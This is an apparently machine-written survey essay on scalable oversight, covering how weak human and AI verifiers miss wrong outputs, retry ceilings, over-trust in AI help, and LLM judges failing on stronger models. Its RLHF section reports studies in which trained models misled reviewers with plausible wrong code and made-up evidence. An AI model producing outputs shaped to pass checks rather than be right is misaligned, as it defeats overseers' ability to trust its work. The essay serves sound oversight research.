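# Whether weak verifiers can detect wrong or adversarial outputs, and how deep checking must go

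## What a weak verifier is and what depth of checking means

Every use of an AI system involves a decision to accept or reject its output. A lawyer reads a contract summary and decides whether to rely on it. A test suite runs a new program and reports a pass or a failure. These decisions also shape AI systems during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring program accepts some of them, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The verifier is the person, model or program that makes the decision, and the producer is the system or person whose work is being judged.

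A verifier is often weaker than the system whose work it checks. AI systems write proofs and programs that most of their users could not have written, and they write them faster than anyone can read. Researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as how to train AI models with limited human supervision, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The overseer lacks time in the first definition and ability in the second. It also need not be a person. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator.

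Researchers have proposed several procedures to help such a verifier, including debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using these procedures in production as of October 2026. So it is still unclear whether a weak verifier can tell right work from wrong, especially when the wrong work was picked or shaped to get past it, and how much of the work it has to look at.

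### Four ways to be weaker

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) groups together supervision that is scarce, limited, or less capable than the system it supervises. Separating these cases helps because a verifier can lack skill, computing power, time or information, and each shortage needs a different remedy.

The familiar reasons a verifier is weak are lack of skill and lack of time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) mentions both, noting that an AI agent may work outside its reviewer's expertise or act too fast for the reviewer to keep up. An accountant who has one afternoon to check a year of ledgers understands every entry but can't read them all. More accountants would solve that problem, and checking a well-chosen sample would also work up to a point. Neither remedy helps a reviewer who lacks the skill to follow the work at all.

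Engineers sometimes limit a verifier's computing power on purpose. SV-COMP is a yearly competition among tools that try to prove properties of programs, such as that a program never misuses memory. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the rules, which give each tool 15 minutes of processor time to reach a verdict. For many tasks, the tool must also produce a "witness", a file of hints that lets a separate program confirm the verdict. That program gets half the tool's memory and five minutes to confirm a claim of correctness. The time limit used to be 15 minutes, but the organisers cut it to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem was to solve.

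A verifier can also be weak because it lacks information, and extra time can't make up for that. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person questioning a large language model (LLM) that answers from a private state the person never sees, such as its internal weights and any documents it has retrieved. In their model, the person's weakness also varies within a single review. How reliably a person carries out a check depends on effort, expertise and how much they must handle at once, and fatigue limits how many checks they can do.

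### Two errors and two guarantees

A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can pass a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or refuse a right one, which is a false rejection. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define the two error rates in the usual way, as the share of wrong outputs that pass and the share of right outputs that fail. They add that someone must decide beforehand what counts as "right". If only the final answer counts, a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is a right output. If the reasoning counts too, the same output is wrong, and a checker that compares only final answers makes a false acceptance when it passes that output.

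Error rates with different denominators are also easy to confuse. One audit in the survey examined 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, mostly rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A large share of the rejections were therefore mistakes, but the false-rejection rate is the share of all correct answers that were rejected. Calculating it would also require knowing how many correct answers the checkers accepted.

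Both rates are averages over some batch of work, whereas soundness and completeness are guarantees from the theory of interactive proofs. Computer scientists developed that theory in the 1980s to study how a limited verifier can question a far more powerful prover (the theory's word for the producer). A check is sound if it accepts a wrong output with at most a stated probability, whatever the producer does, even if the producer knows exactly how the check works. It is complete if it accepts an honest producer's right output with at least a stated probability. The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for a person who makes mistakes in a check and an honest LLM that answers a fair question poorly.

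Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, since a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Zhang and colleagues point out that each further check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail, so adding checks improves soundness and reduces completeness. Suppose a check passes 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. If work must pass five such independent checks, only 1 in 100,000 wrong pieces gets through, but nearly a quarter of the correct work is rejected.

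### How deep a check goes

Depth of checking means both how much of the work the verifier examines and how far it traces each claim before reaching something it can settle itself.

Suppose a competition problem asks for the smallest number with some property, and an AI system answers 17 with a forty-step argument. The checks below run from shallow to deep.

| The verifier examines | In the example | What can still get through |
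|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The text reads like a competent solution | Anything well written |
| The final answer | 17 matches the answer key | The right number from a broken argument |
| Sample tests | 17 has the property; 3, 8 and 12 do not | A smaller number that nobody tried |
| Sampled steps | Five of the forty steps, drawn at random | A single bad step, seven times out of eight |
| Every step | All forty | A valid proof of a slightly different statement |
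| Every step, and whether the right thing was proved | All forty, and the statement against the question | The verifier's own mistakes |

Checks of plausibility, the final answer and sample tests are surface checks because they examine the finished product but not the reasoning behind it. This is a known weakness in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of AI-written solutions to olympiad problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) call a correct final answer necessary but not sufficient, because language models can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

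The bottom row matters most where the rest of the checking is perfect. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may not express the problem somebody had in mind.

The table shows how much of the output the verifier examines, but not how deeply it checks each part. Suppose step 23 reads "this follows from a known theorem". The verifier can take that on trust, or it can look up the theorem and confirm that its conditions hold here. It can also ask for the theorem's proof, then for the proofs of whatever that proof relies on, and stop only at a sum, a record or a definition. A reviewer who reads all forty steps and believes every citation has checked the whole argument, but only one layer deep. The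 human graders for *Hard2Verify* went at least one layer deeper, giving no credit to a step that misstated or misapplied the result it relied on.

Someone can do the work of deep checking in advance. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition answer trivial to check, and that a good set of tests does much the same for a program. But an answer key doesn't show whether the individual steps of a solution are correct. Writing one also requires someone who already knows the answer, and there may be no such person when the producer is more capable than everyone else.

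### Error rates measured on honest work

A verifier's error rates usually come from a trial on a fixed batch of outputs. Suppose 80 of the 100 outputs in a batch are right, and the verifier passes 95% of the right ones (76) and 10% of the wrong ones (2). Then 76 of the 78 outputs that pass are right, or about 97%, and most people would rely on that.

If the check stays the same but something selects the wrong outputs until 90% of them pass, the check still accepts 76 right outputs but also accepts 18 wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are right falls to 76 out of 94, about 81%. Accepting everything without checking would have given 80%, so the check now improves on that by only one percentage point, down from 17.

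This selection can be deliberate, but training also produces it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that developers measure how often a verifier agrees with the truth before anything has searched for behaviour it scores highly. Training then pushes the robot towards situations that the verifier wrongly scores highly, because scores are highest there. Even without such training, a better producer makes more convincing mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier working without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong outputs from a weaker model and 83% from a stronger one, close to the jump in the invented example above.

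The kind of error a verifier makes matters as much as its error rate. A producer can learn nothing from random errors, but if the verifier errs whenever an answer contains a certain phrase, the producer can learn to exploit that phrase.

Even if a verifier's errors are random, repeated attempts can still lead it to accept a wrong output. If it accepts 10% of wrong outputs, it has an 88% chance of accepting at least one of twenty independent wrong attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). This can happen without any intent to deceive, such as when a user keeps asking for new attempts until the tests pass.

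*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when a producer retries until an attempt passes, the verifier's false acceptances put a ceiling on accuracy. More computing power cannot raise that ceiling, because retrying does not make a wrong attempt less likely to pass. If a verifier passes 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and the producer is right one time in ten, then on average 9.5 right attempts and 9 wrong ones pass out of every 100. The first attempt to pass is therefore right about 51% of the time, however many retries are allowed. With the same verifier, a producer that is right less often needs more retries, and its accepted work is less likely to be right.

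*No Free Checker* describes the sensible precaution of scoring the trained system twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers that weren't. A system that has only learned to score well with its training verifier should pass the first check and fail the second. This works only to the extent that the panel's mistakes differ from the original verifier's.

### Is checking easier than doing?

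Much of the hope for weak verifiers rests on the slogan that verification is easier than generation. A sudoku solution, for example, takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to find. If that held generally, a verifier could be much weaker than the producer and still check its work.

The mathematical support comes from NP, roughly the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that anyone with a verifier can also generate solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one until one passes, so the two tasks differ only in how much computation the search takes. Whether some method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which is still open, though most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. The paper notes that the argument does not extend to creative writing and similar work, where the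 verifier is only an approximate judge of quality. Using such a verifier to choose outputs raises their average quality but does not guarantee that any particular output is right.

Wei's "verifier's law" builds on the same asymmetry and predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He counts a task as easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. He acknowledges that checking is not always faster than solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but years to test. One of his examples of easy verification looks weaker than he allows. He writes that a layperson can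 quickly tell whether a site like Instagram works, but that check is quick because it is shallow, and clicking around won't reveal whether the site leaks passwords.

Pandit and colleagues also provide some direct evidence. They had three leading 2025 models grade their own olympiad solutions step by step. On most problems, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. This makes the researchers optimistic that a verifier need not match the producer. But the bar is low, because a model that marked every step "correct" would grade correctly exactly as many steps as it had solved correctly. Beating that score shows that the model catches some of its own errors and rejects few good steps, which falls far short of reliable verification.

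The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the slogan that verification is easier than generation. He argues that people form this intuition on problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition, so it supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy. His counterexample, from outside NP, is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Any beginner can write one in a line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

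The difference arises because the producer can choose a trivial halting program, while the verifier must handle any program it is given. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the point more generally. When a question has a single right answer, anyone who can produce it can check a candidate by comparing the two, so generating is at least as hard as checking. As the number of right answers grows, generating gets easier, while the verifier may still have to rule on borderline cases. But having many right answers doesn't always make checking harder than generating. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, and recognising one is as easy as naming one.

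The usual reply to Wentworth is that a verifier doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. It can refuse whatever it cannot check and ask for something plainer, or for a proof. For example, someone who sees only the product of two large primes will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can do so easily if the producer supplies them. Real review procedures have the same rule. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the person rejects by default any claim they haven't accepted when the allotted questions run out.

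This is a good reply, but it leads to false rejections, which are unavoidable when checking programs. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what a program does, so a verifier that always gives a verdict and never accepts a wrong program must reject some correct ones. SV-COMP, which includes termination among the properties it tests, accounts for this in its scoring. Beyer and Strejček list two points for correctly proving a program correct, minus 32 for wrongly declaring one correct, minus 16 for a false alarm, and zero for failing to decide. Under this scoring, a tool should declare a program correct only when it is more than about 94% sure.

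When a verifier rejects safe programs, the developers of those programs have to work around it, as happens in Linux. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core, where a mistake could crash the machine. A built-in verifier checks each program and rejects any it cannot prove safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get past this verifier, and in every case the original program had been safe. The most common workaround, used in 27 cases, was to split a program into smaller ones. One project had to split its code into seven.

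A weak verifier can accept many of the safe programs it would otherwise reject if the producer supplies proofs. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a set of proposed changes to Linux, takes this approach. The Linux verifier tracks the possible range of each value but not how values relate, so it can reject a program because of a path the program can never take. Under the proposal, the verifier outputs the exact condition it needs proved. A solver outside the kernel, with more than 500,000 lines of code that need not be trusted, searches for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines verifies each step. With these changes, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed, and the longest proofs took about three seconds to check.

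Recovering eighty per cent is impressive, but it requires a question with a formal answer and a solver able to find it. Advice about the bison diet can't be formally proved, so a verifier that refuses what it cannot check will refuse nearly all of it, including the good advice.

Refusal also requires a verifier to recognize when it can't judge an output, and weak verifiers often can't do this. Pandit and colleagues found that their weaker AI graders marked almost every step as correct, rather than being more cautious than the stronger ones.

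## People checking the answers of AI systems

People also overrate their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes returned a program with a hidden mistake. The programmers missed 43 of these mistakes, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the program four or five out of five.

### Checks that could not have exposed the mistake

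Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. Some didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. For one, it was a citation to an article that didn't exist.

Each programmer in the experiment then did six short Python tasks, small functions of the kind a gym's booking software might need. Of every three programs the agent wrote, one was right, one visibly failed the automatic checks, and one had a "silent defect", a mistake that the checks missed. The programmers were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects.

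| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class from the later lists | One member checked into two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
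| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The same tag in both spellings | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Each of these programs gives the right output on many inputs. If no class in the test data starts exactly when another ends, the faulty program returns the same timetable as a correct one, so a programmer could run a hundred such tests without finding the defect.

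In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers went beyond the required automatic checks. In 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 40 cases they looked into a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. The other five examined the wrong risk. For example, trying a cancelled charge is a sensible test of the billing program, but it doesn't test how the program handles refunds.

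Programmers did not always fix a defect when they had output that exposed it. In five cases the programmer didn't realise what the output meant, and in four more the programmer recognised the defect but failed to fix it. That left 26 fixes, plus two by programmers who went through the code and edited it by hand.

The number of checks therefore mattered less than whether any of them could have given a different result for a wrong program. One laboratory volunteer ran some test cases and the automatic checks and, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents made the same assumption about code that passed its tests.

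### Help from an AI assistant

Self-described beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and self-described advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. An AI assistant seems like an obvious way to supply the skill a verifier lacks.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions cover facts, reasoning, values, bias, unsafe actions by AI agents, and deception by AI systems. In one dataset, for example, raters judge whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and in another, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters. Each question received nine judgements: three from raters working alone, three from raters with one kind of help, and three from raters with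 another. Each set of three was treated as a committee, and the most common answer in the set counted as the committee's answer.

In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw the answers in random order and weren't shown the model's confidence. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

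Neither kind of help made much difference to overall accuracy. Committees were right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But with help, the raters got different questions right. The table rescales the results for Sonnet's suggestions to 1,000 questions and splits them by whether Sonnet was right when answering on its own.

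| | Questions | Committee right without help | Committee right with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 (76%) | 546 (84%) | +48 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) | −56 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |

The gain of 48 right answers nearly cancels the loss of 56, so anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the help did almost nothing. The middle row matters most for a verifier, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI when it is right adds nothing. Gemini's help had a similar effect, with committee accuracy falling from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong.

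The 36.7% figure is how often unaided raters answered correctly on questions where Sonnet had failed. These raters never saw an AI answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch the AI's errors on their own. Shi and colleagues also ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of the change.

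One dataset also distorts the total. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 percentage points on FACTS, a set of factual questions that call for web searches, which Sonnet could not run. Without those 300 questions, the committees with suggestions are about one point ahead of the unaided ones instead of slightly behind.

The results on robot plans are harder to explain away. Committees working alone approved about 10% of the unsafe detailed plans, compared with about 19% when they had Sonnet's suggestions and 15% when they had Gemini's help. Committees with either kind of help also rejected fewer safe plans, so the help made raters more permissive.

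Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on a set about which of two replies a user preferred. Raters could not see the ranking, so perhaps the top-ranked answer came with the most convincing reason.

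In one case, an AI assistant presumed a user was male when answering which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. The dataset labels that reply deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included the right answer with the right reason, but also the argument that the assistant had truthfully admitted its ignorance. Two of the three assisted raters accepted that argument.

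The independent judgment that AI help erodes is valuable. Unaided committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while Sonnet was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. Shi and colleagues tried to automate that choice, testing 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. On average, these scored 0.3 points lower than relying on whichever source was better. They had picked tasks on which models still made many mistakes, so people had more chances to correct the AI than they would have on tasks that models do well.

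### Research that confirms the answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers time and outside sources to check answers from GPT-4. Each freelancer received 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer.

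Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer unread would have been about as accurate as spending 20 minutes checking each one.

Searching online also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, whether or not they were right, although confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. Many participants took a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. One of them, who ended up more confident in a wrong answer, wrote "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B". But a layperson may not know where to look for a contradiction in evidence law, and a search in the wrong place can find nothing even when the answer is wrong. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions in its list were likely to lead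 a non-expert towards the right answer.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues had found more encouraging results in an influential 2022 experiment. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people without the model or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which sounds like real oversight.

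Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation, that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. Consistent with this, on questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. People did best when they sent no messages.

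The evidence for this is indirect. Hard questions would also produce longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people used. The pattern also did not appear in the experiment's other task. That task asked about long stories that participants had no time to finish, so they could rarely have known the answer themselves.

Still, a person and a model together could outscore either one alone without the person evaluating the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and defers to the model on the other 60, while the model is right on 60% of each group. The person corrects the model's 16 errors in the first group and accepts all 24 in the second, so together they score 76. The model alone would score 60, and the person alone would score about 55 by guessing among four options on the 60 unknown questions.

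Now suppose the questions get harder, and the person knows only five of the 100 while a better model gets 80% of them right. The person corrects one error and accepts the other 19. Their joint score rises to 81, but the person now accepts 95% of the model's wrong answers, up from 60%. If the better model also knows everything the person knows, the person corrects no errors at all. A producer trying to get a wrong answer accepted would only have to choose a question the person doesn't know the answer to.

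A smaller experiment in *Confirmation Bias* used questions on which the researchers expected unaided people to do little better than guess. The 192 participants discussed them with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Participants who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the model's own score.

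### Training on people's approval

Nobody in these experiments had trained the AI to get past human checkers, but ordinary training might teach it to do so by accident. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually train a second model to predict them and use its scores as the reward.

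*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects people's ability to check a model's answers. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one specific to the task and one built from general human preferences. Thirty-five reviewers, who could see the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests.

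Training the model made reviewers approve more of its answers but barely made the answers more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The rise did not come from reviewers spending less time, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

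The programming task shows how shallow checks can affect what a model learns. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, including tests not used in training. The programs were also harder to read, so reviewers depended more on testing. On the passages, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

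Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a tenth of the average length, so the model lacked the text it needed to answer most questions. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

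They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, though training still didn't reduce accuracy as it had in the original setup. So the missing text was a large part of the problem, but probably not all of it. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. The original researchers reply that cutting long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story simulates review by people who have no time to read it.

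The criticism does not affect the human ratings. Reviewers with the passage in front of them accepted 70% of the wrong answers from a model that training had rewarded for sounding right, which is useful to know about any producer under similar pressure. The criticism does weaken the claim that standard RLHF will produce such a model. The programming result holds up better. Although the code also cut about 30% of the programming problems short, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

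*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that satisfaction and misleading language both increased after RLHF. More than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating after training, well above the share before. On the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading all became more common. These results do not measure whether reviewers can spot wrong answers.

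### Where help worked

Help did improve people's judgement in some of these experiments. The largest gain in Shi and colleagues' study came on questions about bias and fairness. On the 58 of these questions reserved for testing, committees' accuracy rose from 37.9% without help to 69.0% with Sonnet's suggestions and 72.4% with Gemini's smaller questions. However, Sonnet alone scored 84.5% and Gemini alone 72.4%, so people improved by moving towards the model, and letting it decide would have been at least as accurate.

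Committees that used Gemini's help scored 66.5% across the whole test set, compared with 64.6% for unaided committees and 64.9% for Gemini alone. This small advantage over Gemini came from a method that left at least some of the work to the rater.

Withholding the AI's conclusion may be more promising. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think a problem through, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice.

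The freelancers in *Confirmation Bias* gave their own estimate before they read GPT-4's answer, but they still moved towards that answer when it was wrong. Most of them knew little about surgery or Lojban, so their first estimate gave them no strong reason to resist GPT-4's answer. Asking people to judge independently first should work best when they know enough about the subject to do so.

Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this still holds, human reviewers will help in this way on fewer tasks as AI systems improve.

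People can also learn to check better. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks than before, but their checks produced evidence of the defect more often, and they were better at recognising it. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect of a single visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between, although those 11 cases involved only six people. The researchers could tell the programmers which of their programs were wrong only because the researchers had planted the mistakes.

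## AI graders scoring solutions from stronger models

Because human checking is expensive, AI developers leave much of it to other AI models. A grader, often called an LLM judge, receives a problem and a proposed solution, often without an answer key, then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict or a score. Developers use the result to choose among several attempts or as the reward in reinforcement learning. A company training its most capable model so far has no better model to use as the grader, so the grader is often a weak verifier.

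### Why stronger producers get more errors past a grader

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. For each problem, they each graded eight attempts from every model, half of them wrong where possible. An attempt counted as right if its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was flawed.

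The share of errors a grader caught depended heavily on which model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite the resulting jump in false acceptances.

The comparison used only problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the drop. The examples Zhou and colleagues examined suggest another reason. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong.

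Graders accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easy problems than on hard ones, but they did not reliably catch a larger share of wrong solutions. One likely reason is that graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. They are more likely to get a hard problem wrong, and then they reject correct solutions that don't match their own answer.

Better problem-solvers were better graders on average, but the benefit depended on how hard the problems were. On maths problems of medium difficulty, grading accuracy rose steadily with the grader's own problem-solving skill. On hard ones, it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On easy ones, small differences in skill greatly affected accuracy once a grader could solve about 90% of the problems itself.

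Graders catch more of the errors in weaker models' solutions, so filtering helps those models more. When GPT-4o filtered solutions to fairly easy maths problems, the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Filtering helped strong models only a little, and GPT-4o filtered their solutions only slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

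Two graders that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors from stronger producers. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, but the proposed explanation is that stronger producers make more coherent errors, and better models' errors will probably be even more coherent.

### Second opinions and shared mistakes

If a stronger grader isn't available, a different one may help. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a version of this idea that takes very little compute. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a second model can measure how improbable the first model's answer is without reasoning about it or giving a verdict. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second may give "1942" a low probability, which flags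 a possible error.

The score is how often a randomly chosen wrong answer was more surprising to the second model than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the second model's surprise scored 73%, compared with about 60% for the first model's own uncertainty. A much more accurate second model was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones than a slightly more accurate one. The best scores came from models of similar size but different families, presumably because models from different families make different mistakes.

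On TriviaQA, which asks open questions without answer options, the second model's ability did matter, because a model can only assign low probability to a wrong fact if it has learned the right one. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy scored 78%, and pairs with a small gap scored 59%.

So a model from another family can replace a stronger one on some tasks, but this is little evidence about weak verifiers, because none of the checkers was less accurate than its producer. Even models of the same size differed in capability. In the best-scoring pair, Qwen-7B was about 15 points more accurate on the test than OLMo-7B, the model it checked. The result closest to a test of a weaker checker is discouraging. On TriviaQA, where Qwen-7B was only one point better than Mistral-7B, its surprise at Mistral's answers scored 42%, worse than guessing.

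A deeper check also did much better on arithmetic word problems. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers scored 90%, while surprise alone scored 62% and asking the second model whether the first answer was right scored 60%.

A second grader helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. If two graders each accept 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong answers get past both. But if both accept the same wrong answers, 20% still get through, and the second grader adds unearned confidence without catching any more errors.

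The same problem limits larger panels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, a system that combines many weak graders, and used 33 of them to choose among repeated attempts by Llama 3.3 70B. Some graders were far better than others, so weighting their scores by accuracy beat a simple average by up to 11.2 percentage points. But finding those weights required an answer key for the whole test, which a grader is supposed to replace.

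Weaver instead estimates each grader's accuracy mainly from how often the graders agree, and needs right answers for only about 1% of the questions. In a simplified version, suppose graders make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on right and wrong solutions. Two graders with accuracies *a* and *b* then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). This formula lets us calculate the accuracies of three graders without an answer key. If the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively.

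Now suppose two of the three graders always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while the third is independent and right 90% of the time. The first two agree with each other 100% of the time and with the third 66% of the time. The same calculation then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the first two and only 66% for the third, even though the third is the most accurate.

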